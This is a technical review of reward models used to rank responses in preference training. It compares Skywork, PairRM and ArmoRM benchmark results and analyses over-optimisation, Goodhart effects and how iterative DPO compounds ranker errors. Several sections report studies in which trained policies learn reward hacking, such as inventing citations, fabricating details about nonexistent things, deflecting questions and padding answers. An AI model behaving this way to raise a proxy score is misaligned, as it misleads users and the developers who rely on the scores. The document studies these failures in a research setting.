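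Checking the preference pairs improved models more than adding unchecked pairs did. In an earlier version of the dataset, adding 12 million unchecked pairs produced almost no improvement, while 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best open 70-billion-parameter model. Filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3 points.

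The table shows results on RewardBench and on a set of human votes from Chatbot Arena, along with an average over seven benchmarks. The votes come from Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark that Frick, Li and colleagues built to predict how well a reward model will work in training (*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, 2024).

| Model | Parameters | RewardBench | Arena votes | Average of seven |
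|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6B | 85.2 | 65.3 | 70.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-1B | 1B | 89.9 | 66.6 | 72.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 8B | 96.4 | 77.3 | 85.8 |
| ArmoRM | 8B | 90.4 | 60.6 | 67.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 27B | 94.3 | 63.6 | 71.2 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 70B | 95.1 | 64.2 | 73.8 |
| GPT-4o | – | 86.7 | 67.7 | 70.4 |

The 0.6-billion-parameter model performs about as well as a 27-billion-parameter model from the year before. The 8-billion-parameter version scores 15 points higher, so size still helps when the data is equally good.

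Liu and colleagues also trained reward models on dozens of existing datasets, one at a time. Training on Unified-Feedback, a collection from the LLM-Blender project, gave an average score of 67.7, and a version of UltraFeedback gave 68.8. Combining all the datasets gave 68.9, slightly below the best single dataset, which was neither of these two. The public data available in PairRM's time seems to have limited what any reward model could learn.

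For best-of-five ranking, the 0.6B Skywork model also needs less compute than PairRM, despite having more parameters. With a 50-token prompt and 600-token answers, PairRM processes 20 sequences of 1,250 tokens to compare every pair in both orders. The Skywork model processes five sequences of 650 tokens. It therefore uses about a fifth of PairRM's compute, estimated as tokens times parameters. Liu and colleagues trained it on texts of up to 16,000 tokens, so it should rarely have to cut an answer short.

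The small models' main weakness is their sensitivity to style. RM-Bench, one of the seven benchmarks, varies the style of responses separately from their content. In its hardest condition, where the worse response has the more attractive style, the 0.6B model scores 54.8% and the 1B model 57.8%, against 50% for guessing. The 8B model scores 86.5%. This is a serious flaw in a ranker because policies under training can easily learn to write in an attractive style.

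Researchers still used these models as public baselines in 2026. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can predict what a particular user would prefer. Skywork's 1B model scored 62.1%, 70.8% and 67.9% in three domains, and its 3B version scored 60.9%, 70.4% and 69.2%. The best model overall, Gemini 3 Flash, scored below 76% in every domain. Extra parameters seem to help little here, probably because these models learned what people prefer in general rather than what a particular user prefers.

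### RewardBench 2

By 2025, the best models scored above 95% on RewardBench, which left little room to tell them apart. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test of 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. In five of its six domains, a reward model must give the highest score to the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%.

A ranker scores lower on this test than on pairs because any one of three wrong responses can beat the right one. If it picks the right response in 80% of pairs and its scores scatter on a bell curve, it will put the right response first among four only about 61% of the time.

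| Domain | What the correct response does | Skywork 0.6B | Skywork 1B | Skywork 8B (Llama) | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Avoids factual errors | 58.2 | 60.9 | 84.6 | 82.7 |
| Precise instructions | Obeys a rule such as "no letter u" | 40.0 | 45.6 | 66.2 | 41.9 |
| Math | Gets the right answer | 71.6 | 59.6 | 77.6 | 74.9 |
| Safety | Refuses, fully or in part, where it should | 84.4 | 87.3 | 96.7 | 89.5 |
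| Focus | Answers the question asked | 79.4 | 89.3 | 98.4 | 86.2 |
| Ties | (several correct responses) | 34.0 | 43.1 | 81.2 | 83.7 |
| Average | | 61.3 | 64.3 | 84.1 | 76.5 |

The small models do well on safety and focus, the two areas where PairRM did badly on the original RewardBench. They are much weaker on factuality, where they trail the 8B model by about 25 points. This is unsurprising, since a small model stores fewer facts and so recognises fewer errors. The 0.6B model's lead over the 1B model in mathematics probably comes from its Qwen base. Malik and colleagues found that reward models built on a Qwen chat model were unusually good at mathematics, regardless of their preference training data.

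The Ties domain uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A model gets credit for scoring every right answer above every wrong one, and more credit if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right ones. The 0.6B model scores only 34.0, which is a concern for anyone training on its rankings. If it regularly scores "red" above "green", best-versus-worst training can teach the policy to stop answering "green", even though that answer is also correct.

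Malik and colleagues report no results for small encoders. The usual way of running the test wouldn't work for TinyRM, because its input holds only two responses. A developer would have to run it on all six pairs of the four responses and count wins, and the Ties domain would need many more comparisons.

### Agreement with current human votes

On older Arena votes, the small Skywork models do about as well as GPT-4o, but newer votes are harder to predict. *DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested two reward models on pairs of Chatbot Arena answers where the voter had picked a clear winner. One is the public Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, and the other is a private 32-billion-parameter model that the company behind the Arena trained on more than five million human preferences.

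| Type of prompt | Private 32B model | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Mathematics | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Other expert knowledge | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| Everyday requests | 74.2% | 59.6% |

Each domain has 120 to 376 pairs, so the margins of error are at least five points either way. The Skywork model's result on coding may therefore be hardly better than guessing, which scores 50%. The same model scores 93.7% on RewardBench and 70.6% on the older Arena votes.

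One likely reason for the drop is that strong models' answers are now closer in quality. Overlap between training and test data may also have inflated the older result. When Liu and colleagues trained reward models on one dataset at a time, the model that best predicted the older Arena votes was one trained on 100,000 other Arena votes. The private model's lead may well come partly from the same advantage, as well as from its size.

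Li and colleagues had 18 leading chat models answer the same prompts, then ranked the chat models using only the reward models' verdicts. With the private model, the rank correlation with the Arena's public leaderboards was between 0.85 and 0.87 in the three technical domains. With the weaker Skywork model, it was 0.51 for coding, 0.54 for mathematics and 0.25 for other expert knowledge. Random errors would mostly average out over the hundreds of prompts in each domain, so many of the Skywork model's errors must be systematic.

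Li and colleagues tested no model below 8 billion parameters. Within the Skywork series, the 0.6B model scores about five points lower than this 8B model on the older votes, so it probably wouldn't outscore the 8B model on the new ones.

### Whether a more accurate ranker trains a better policy

A ranker's accuracy matters to a developer only if it leads to better answers from the policy. Frick and colleagues tested this by training policies on different reward models and having people judge the results. Among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies. Developers had by then been tuning their models to RewardBench for some time, so the remaining differences at the top may have reflected how well a model fitted the benchmark, and the result doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench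 shared a base model or had very similar training data.

Accuracy on a good benchmark predicts best-of-n performance well. Malik and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open chat model, on seven tasks that included mathematics, coding and general chat. They then used each of 113 reward models to pick the best answer to each prompt. The quality of the chosen answers correlated at 0.87 with the reward models' scores on RewardBench 2. They used a fairly weak chat model because stronger ones answered so many questions correctly that the choice of answer hardly mattered.

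The results were different for training. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same chat model with PPO. Before training, the chat model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 score | Policy's score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, ordinary | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on Tulu, deliberately or unusually poor | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
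| Built on Tulu, trained on unrelated prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

A very poor reward model ruined the policy, but above a score of about 50, higher accuracy did not produce a better policy. Among the nine ordinary models, the best policy came from the one with the second-lowest score. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each set of runs, which may hide differences that would appear if training continued.

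The three reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were the best at choosing among 16 answers but among the worst when used for training. Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model for PPO should come from the same lineage as the policy. Wu and colleagues, however, gained 11 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 by training Mistral with PairRM, which is built on DeBERTa, a different type of network. The lineage effect may be specific to PPO, or to tasks with right answers, which made up most of Malik and colleagues' test.

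Liu and colleagues found a much closer link between accuracy and training results. They trained two policies by reinforcement learning with four Skywork reward models and averaged the results over four chat benchmarks.

| Reward model | Its RewardBench score | Its average on seven benchmarks | Llama-3.1-8B policy | Qwen2.5-7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised fine-tuning only) | – | – | 33.2 | 40.0 |
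| First series, 8B | 93.1 | 69.1 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| First series, 27B | 94.3 | 71.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| V2, 4B (Qwen3) | 93.4 | 77.8 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| V2, 8B (Llama 3.1) | 96.4 | 85.8 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

For both policies, ranking the reward models by how much they improved the policy gives the same order as ranking them by their seven-benchmark average. RewardBench alone would have ranked the 27B model above the 4B model, even though the 4B model trained better policies. Lineage doesn't seem to matter much here either. The Qwen-based 4B reward model improved the Llama policy by five points, and the Llama-based 8B model was the best for the Qwen policy. This evidence is limited because it covers only four reward models, all from one developer, but it suggests that higher accuracy still helps when the goal is better chat answers and several benchmarks measure the accuracy.

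*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces MRMBench, a benchmark that tests a reward model's internal vectors rather than its choice between two responses. It freezes the reward model and trains a simple classifier on those vectors to predict whether a response is, for example, harmful, correct or wordy. If the classifier succeeds, the vectors contain that information.

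Huo and colleagues trained ten reward models on between 50,000 and 400,000 preference pairs from LLM-Blender's Unified-Feedback, and used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy with PPO. For each of six qualities, the reward model's accuracy correlated at more than 0.8 with the policy's win rate on that quality. But the ten models differed only in base model size and amount of data, and more data would probably improve both accuracy and win rate. The high correlations may not hold for reward models from different developers, which most users have to choose between.

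Huo and colleagues also used the same vectors as a rough measure of confidence. They grouped the vectors of labelled examples into clusters and, during PPO, discarded any response whose vector was far from every cluster. This raised the policy's win rate from 57.3% to 62.5%. Discarding the same number of responses at random lowered it to 54.3%, so the benefit came from which responses they discarded.

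### How clearly a ranker separates a policy's own answers

Pairwise accuracy ignores the size of the gap between two scores, and in reinforcement learning the gap matters. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that if a policy trains on a proxy that gives nearly equal scores to the policy's own answers, both the proxy reward and the gold reward rise slowly, however accurate the proxy is.

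Suppose a policy writes five answers, and two reward models both rank them correctly:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Answer D | Answer E | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| Model Y | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.0002 |

Both have a pairwise accuracy of 100%. Policy-gradient methods push each answer's probability up or down according to how far its reward is from the average, so the pushes from Y are 100 times weaker, but the penalty for moving away from the reference policy is just as strong. Multiplying all of Y's scores by 100 would solve the problem for this prompt. It wouldn't help if Y also gave scores ten points apart on other prompts, because those gaps would grow to 1,000.

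A less accurate reward model with larger gaps between its scores can therefore train a policy better, at least for a while. The best choice also depends on the policy. A reward model may clearly separate a weak policy's answers, since some are good and some are terrible, but give almost the same score to everything a stronger policy writes. Razin and colleagues point out that no benchmark with a fixed set of responses can detect this. This may partly explain why accuracy predicted so little in Malik and colleagues' PPO runs.

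The proof covers policy-gradient training, and its consequences differ across the recipes that use PairRM. Small score gaps don't slow DPO down, because it ignores their size. But they make the order of the responses less reliable, and DPO gives a near-random choice the same weight as a clear one. SPPO is closer to the case in the proof, since its targets shrink along with the gaps. When the gaps for a prompt are small, the policy is protected from noise but learns little from that prompt.

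A ranker with an excellent benchmark score may be close to guessing on the policy's own answers. A developer can check for this before training by sampling a few hundred sets of answers from the policy and looking at the spread of the ranker's scores. With a pairwise model, it also helps to count how often the winner changes when the two answers swap places.

### Replacing PairRM with a larger ranker

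SimPO, a 2024 variant of DPO, first ranked its sampled responses with PairRM and later switched to ArmoRM, which has 8 billion parameters and scores 90.4 on RewardBench, against PairRM's 59.2. Comparing results before and after the switch isolates the effect of the better ranker only if the training settings stayed the same, and a new set of preference pairs often needs new settings.

Two studies with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and UltraFeedback prompts allow a similar comparison. On AlpacaEval 2.0, Wu and colleagues' SPPO with PairRM ended at a length-controlled win rate of 38.77%, while Xiao, Ye and colleagues' best-versus-worst DPO with ArmoRM reached about 45%. The second study sampled far more responses per prompt, but the extra samples made this model worse, so they don't explain its lead. The studies also used different losses and settings, which may account for some of the gap, but a better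 ranker is a plausible reason for much of it.

It is less clear that people would notice the same improvement, because a ranker can also raise the win rate by favoring the same kinds of responses as AlpacaEval's judge. On the older Arena votes, ArmoRM's choices matched people's only 60.6% of the time, almost five points less often than those of Skywork's 0.6B model. The Skywork model would be a better test of the benefit of higher accuracy, because a developer could replace PairRM with it and keep the policy, the prompts and the loss unchanged, without moving to a ranker 20 times PairRM's size.

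## Why optimising against an imperfect ranker eventually backfires

A ranker that is often wrong can still improve a policy, as long as its mistakes are random. Suppose that the true quality of a policy's responses to a prompt follows a bell curve, that the ranker's scores do too, and that the two have a correlation of ρ (technically, that they are jointly normal). The ranker then picks the better of two random responses with probability

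pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

For a ranker with 67% accuracy, the correlation between its scores and true quality is 0.5. For one with 75% accuracy, it is 0.71. The top-scoring response of five scores 1.16 standard deviations above the mean on average. Multiplying that by the correlation gives its average gain in true quality, which is 0.58 standard deviations with the first ranker and 0.82 with the second.

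| Pairwise accuracy | Correlation | Gain from best of 5 | Best of 16 | Best of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| 67% | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.37 |
| 75% | 0.71 | 0.82 | 1.25 | 1.94 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 1.11 | 1.68 | 2.61 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.16 | 1.77 | 2.75 |

Pairing the top-ranked response with the bottom-ranked one also makes the training labels more reliable than the ranker's accuracy suggests. If the ranker is 67% accurate, the response it ranks first out of five is better than the one it ranks last about 81% of the time. At 75% accuracy, this rises to about 92%.

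A policy's own responses are often close in quality. PairRM is 64.9% accurate on similarly rated MT-Bench answers. With the same accuracy on the policy's responses, its scores would have a correlation of 0.45 with quality, and using it to choose the best of five responses would raise quality by about half a standard deviation.

### Random error wastes effort but never reverses the gain

In this model, a response that scores s standard deviations above the mean has an expected quality of ρ × s. Sampling more responses raises s, so expected quality keeps rising too. Gao and colleagues prove this for a proxy that equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. The real share of any gain in the proxy score is then

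real share = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

At a correlation of 0.5, the noise has three times the variance of quality, so only a quarter of any gain in the proxy score is a real gain in quality. If selection raises the proxy score by 4 points, quality rises by 1 point, and the other 3 points come from choosing responses whose errors happen to raise their scores. This share stays the same however hard the developer selects. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold reward rose and then fell, so they conclude that independent noise of this kind can't be the only problem.

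Best-of-n is also a mild form of optimisation. The formula log n − (n − 1)/n gives a KL of only 0.81 nats for best-of-5. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula is an upper bound, although many papers treat it as exact. If a policy has only two possible responses and produces each half the time, the KL can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. For long chat answers the formula is close to exact, because the policy is unlikely to produce the same answer twice. If no response has a probability above 1 in 10,000, the formula overstates the KL of best-of-5 by at most 0.004 nats.

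The KL divergence from the original policy also limits how much any ranker can improve responses. Aouad and colleagues prove that if gold rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, no policy within K nats of the original can raise the average gold reward by more than σ√(2K). For best-of-5 sampling, at 0.81 nats, the limit is 1.27 standard deviations, and a perfect ranker gains 1.16.

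### Errors that reverse the gain

A ranker can be systematically wrong and still harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every response's true reward. This makes every score wrong but leaves the order unchanged, so best-of-n works perfectly. The error becomes harmful when it favours a kind of response that selection or training can make more common.

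Suppose 99% of a policy's responses are ordinary, and the ranker's scores for them have a correlation of 0.5 with their quality. The other 1% contain an invented citation, which the ranker scores as good evidence. These responses score 5 standard deviations above the mean score, although their quality is 2 standard deviations below the mean quality.

| Responses sampled | Chance that the winner has an invented citation | Average score of the winner | Average true quality of the winner |
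|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| 5 | 5% | 1.35 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.87 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 15% | 2.25 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 39% | 3.34 | −0.11 |
| 200 | 87% | 4.70 | −1.55 |

The score rises in every row of the table, but quality peaks at around ten samples and then falls below its starting point. The flaw would barely show up on a benchmark of random pairs. Only 2% of such pairs include an invented citation, so the ranker's pairwise accuracy drops from 66.7% to 65.4%. PairRM's tendency to rank compliance above refusal is an error of this type, and it affects far more than 1% of pairs on harmful prompts.

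Optimisation can backfire even if the ranker's errors don't favour bad responses on average. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a ranker that scores very good and very bad responses exactly but is erratic on mediocre ones. Quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Within one standard deviation of the mean, the ranker adds an error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 2. Among responses scoring above 3, mediocre ones that the ranker overrated outnumber excellent ones by about 37 to 1. As the developer selects more strictly, the average quality of the winners approaches that of an ordinary response.

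Selection can also fail because the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that very large errors are rare, but much less rare than on a bell curve. Suppose the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x². A policy that behaves as before 99.9% of the time, and otherwise writes a response with an error of 10,000, raises its average score by 10. Responses with errors that large were originally 1 in 100 million, yet making them this much more common gives a KL divergence from the original policy of only about 0.01 nats. The other 99.9% of responses are no better than before. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that, with heavy-tailed errors, some policies reach any score you like at a KL divergence close to zero without improving in quality. A KL penalty doesn't rule these policies out. If the errors are independent of quality, increasingly strong selection eventually returns quality to its starting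 level, but no lower.

Actual reward models show little sign of heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found that the scores mostly looked like a bell curve. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A model that wrote the best one 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the original model, and its average score would rise by only about 0.02. They didn't search every possible sequence, so they can't exclude rarer and larger errors. SPPO has some protection anyway, because its win rates lie between 0.1 and 0.9 however extreme PairRM's score is. DPO doesn't use the size of the scores. Five samples will also seldom include a response with a one-in-a-million error.

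A third cause is that the policy starts to produce responses unlike those the ranker was trained on. Gao and colleagues give the example of a proxy trained on data in which longer answers were always better, which may learn that longer is better without limit. This rule works until the policy's answers grow longer than any in the data, after which the proxy rewards padding. They attribute the decline in their own experiments mainly to this shift in responses. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the proxies' errors depend on quality. The two explanations are compatible, since a length rule that fails on very long answers produces that kind of dependence.

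A decline in true quality is not certain. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites earlier work on selection in which true quality could rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The outcome depends on the ranker's particular errors, so researchers have to measure it.

### The over-optimisation curves

Gao and colleagues started with a policy of 1.2 billion parameters and optimised it against proxies that had learned from the 6-billion-parameter gold model's labels. They then fitted curves to the gold score, using the distance d = √KL:

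best-of-n: gold gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = d(α − β log d)

α describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and β describes how strongly the errors reduce it as the policy moves away. (This β is unrelated to the β in DPO.) With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2, or 4 nats, with a gain of 1.0, and returns to zero at d = 4, or 16 nats. In general, best-of-n loses its whole gain at four times the KL of its peak. The reinforcement learning curve declines more gently and loses its gain at about 7.4 times the KL of its own peak.

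Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve after seeing data for up to 1,000 samples per prompt (about 6 nats), and the curve then correctly predicted the results for 60,000 samples (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning curve can't be right for very small distances, because its slope is infinite at zero.

Larger proxies gave better results, and the improvement was smooth enough to predict. For reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every proxy size, while β fell steadily as the proxies grew. A larger proxy therefore didn't speed up early progress much, but it let the policy improve further before the proxy's errors outweighed the gains. PairRM's size is within the range that Gao and colleagues tested.

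More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training a proxy for four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons hardly lowered its loss, from 0.686 to 0.684 (guessing gives 0.693). Training it for one pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered the loss to 0.655.

Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same.

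One of Gao and colleagues' examples shows how untidy the process is for a single prompt, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, the winning answer was a sponge, which is correct. With 100 to 1,000 samples, it was a confused description of a tornado. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. With 30,000 samples, the winner was a wrong answer about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the correct answer.

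Aouad and colleagues have since measured how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and tried best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples (about 8 nats). The highest gold score grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this form explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line. Growth with log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root.

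Their theory implies that the safe KL budget grows only with log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Doubling the data adds about 0.7 nats, and going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 adds 6.2. A developer who plans to optimise much harder against a ranker therefore can't easily compensate by collecting more labels of the same kind.

Real labels are also noisier than a gold model's. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with open models and flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. Their proxies had 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters and reached 60% to 75% accuracy, a range that includes many of PairRM's results on ordinary chat. Both best-of-n and PPO still over-optimised against single proxies.

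### DPO has the same problem

DPO doesn't train a separate reward model, so it has no obvious proxy to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summarising Reddit posts. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven strengths of the KL constraint, and GPT-4 judged the models' summaries against those in the dataset.

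Win rates rose and then fell as the policy moved further from its starting point. With loose constraints, the policies did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model began to decline almost at once, and the largest held up better. IPO, whose loss aims for a fixed gap between the two responses, over-optimised less than DPO.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. Their best-of-n curve, a quadratic in d, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a rise and then a fall in win rate, but don't show which of these two curves is better.

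Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the fact that many different policies can minimise the DPO loss. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the dataset contains one vote for the first over the second and one for the second over the first. The loss is lowest when the policy treats these two equally. A policy that writes each of them half the time does this, but so does one that almost always writes the third response, which nobody has judged. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of the possible responses, so the loss has many solutions that favour unjudged ones.

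The usual training statistics don't reveal when optimisation has started to backfire. For DPO, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward was closely related to the win rate. The smaller models' implicit rewards also correlated more strongly with response length, which suggests that a model with little capacity relies on simple features.

These runs used a fixed set of human comparisons, so some of the decline may be ordinary overfitting. Iterative DPO avoids part of that by sampling new responses each round. But it also brings back a separate proxy, the ranker, whose errors the policy can learn.

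### What policies learn from a small ranker's errors

In experiments from 2026, proxy and gold scores also diverged, though the gold score did not always fall. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward came from rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. On a medical benchmark, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600, while the proxy score rose to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

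Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, found a plateau instead. They used reinforcement learning to train two policies, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B, against two proxies built on the same base models. The gold reward was the average of two Skywork-Reward-V2 models of about 8 billion parameters each. The gold score rose, levelled off and never dropped more than 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. By the end, between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score.

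Random error can't explain this result, because it would keep the unmatched share constant. In one run, the share grew from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600.

Wang and colleagues matched the two proxies for accuracy, at 79.8% each, but the policies trained with them learned opposite habits. The researchers tested the policies on ordinary factual questions and on questions about studies, laws, towns and other things that don't exist.

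| Policy | Proxy used in training | Factual questions answered correctly | Factual questions left unanswered | Details invented about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | None | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 2% | 98% | 30% |

The Qwen proxy gave higher scores to confident, specific answers, and policies trained against it invented details almost every time. The Llama proxy favoured signs of diligence, and policies trained against it mostly explained how to look the answer up instead of answering. Pairwise accuracy did not predict which behaviour would develop.

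This table also makes the plateau less reassuring, because a stable average can hide a collapse on one type of request. The Llama policy went from answering 35% of factual questions correctly to 2%, but the average gold score didn't fall, presumably because the prompts behind it included few questions of this kind.

Training didn't amplify every error in the proxies. Both proxies gave about the same score whether or not a response went along with a user's wrong suggestion, although the gold reward was clearly lower when it did. After training, the policies were no more likely to go along with wrong suggestions. Wang and colleagues conclude that training increases behaviour that raises the proxy score and leaves in place bad behaviour that the proxy overlooks. PairRM's tendency to rank compliant responses higher is therefore a bigger worry than a fault it can't detect.

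Training also exposed errors that selection did not. When the Qwen policy was trained against the Qwen proxy, formatting came to account for 35% of the unmatched gain, but it accounted for none under best-of-n, even with 256 samples. A ranker that has worked well for choosing among samples may therefore still be unsafe to train against.

### How rounds of training compound

Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the KL penalty, which tied the policy to its starting point for the whole run. In iterative DPO, the trained policy usually becomes the reference for the next round, so KL is no longer measured from the original starting point. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) describes this as resetting the KL penalty to zero, and presents it as an advantage because a distant reference would hold the policy back. However, *TPMM-DPO*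 (2026) points out that if noisy preferences have biased the policy, the next round starts from that bias and can amplify it.

The size of the effect follows from the exact solution that DPO is based on, which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, apply to each round:

π_next(y) ∝ π(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Here r(y) is the ranker's score for response y, and β is again the strength of the KL penalty. If the ranker gives the same scores every time, T rounds multiply the original probabilities by exp(T × r(y)/β). Suppose two responses start out equally likely and their scores differ by β. The odds in favour of the higher-scoring response are 2.7 to 1 after one round and 20 to 1 after three. Three rounds at β = 0.1 therefore have the same effect as one round at β = 0.033, which a cautious developer might never have chosen.

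KL from the original policy grows even faster. If the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of β, each round moves the policy 0.5 nats from its current reference, but after T rounds the policy is T²/2 nats from the original. The last column below uses the best-of-n curve with the same invented values as before, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Round | KL from the previous policy | KL from the original policy | Gold gain so far |
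|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 8.0 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 0.41 |

A developer who measures KL only against the current reference would see the same small divergence every round, including the rounds that make the policy worse.

Repeated rounds of best-of-n also compound. A result by Beirami and colleagues implies that if a policy learns to imitate its own best-of-5 answers exactly, and does this three times with the same ranker, it becomes equivalent to best-of-125 from the original policy. Its KL divergence from the original policy is then up to 3.84 nats, compared with up to 0.81 after one round. In the earlier example, invented citations would rise from 1% of responses to 5%, then 22%, then 71%. Average quality would be 0.45 after the first round, 0.32 after the second and −1.06 after the third.

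These calculations describe an ideal case. DPO stops well before it reaches the exact solution, and r(y) changes between rounds because PairRM's scores depend on the responses it compares. The calculations also assume that the ranker never changes. Gao and colleagues estimate that collecting new labels and training a new reward model for each of k rounds would add β × d × log k to the final gold score, where β is the β in their curve. In simulations, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found less over-optimisation with each retraining, although the improvement levelled off after about three rounds. Training against the same copy of PairRM every time doesn't bring this benefit.

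PairRM's output can also hide the decline, because PairRM only compares responses with one another. If all five responses to a prompt contain invented citations, PairRM still ranks one first and one last, and DPO trains on that pair as usual.

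## What happened in repeated training against PairRM

Wu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 against PairRM with three different losses, for three rounds each. The base model, the prompts and the ranker stayed the same, which makes this the clearest comparison of how different losses cope with PairRM's errors. Besides DPO and SPPO, they used the fixed-gap loss IPO:

loss = [ β × (log-ratio of chosen − log-ratio of rejected) − 1 ]²

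The log-ratios are the same as in DPO.

### Three losses, one ranker

The win rates below come from AlpacaEval 2.0. GSM8K is a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, and the last column averages the scores on GSM8K and five other tests that have known answers.

| Model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) | GSM8K | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
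| Before training | 17.11 | 14.72 | 1,676 | 41.93 | 65.74 |
| DPO, round 1 | 23.81 | 20.44 | 1,723 | 40.33 | 65.62 |
| DPO, round 2 | 24.23 | 24.46 | 2,028 | 39.95 | 65.38 |
| DPO, round 3 | 22.30 | 23.39 | 2,189 | 32.30 | 64.52 |
| IPO, round 1 | 23.78 | 20.77 | 1,693 | 43.75 | 66.52 |
| IPO, round 2 | 21.08 | 23.38 | 2,660 | 39.20 | 64.66 |
| IPO, round 3 | 20.06 | 22.47 | 2,760 | 37.45 | 64.72 |
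| SPPO, round 1 | 24.79 | 23.51 | 1,855 | 43.82 | 66.67 |
| SPPO, round 2 | 26.89 | 27.62 | 2,019 | 44.35 | 66.75 |
| SPPO, round 3 | 28.53 | 31.02 | 2,163 | 42.68 | 66.40 |

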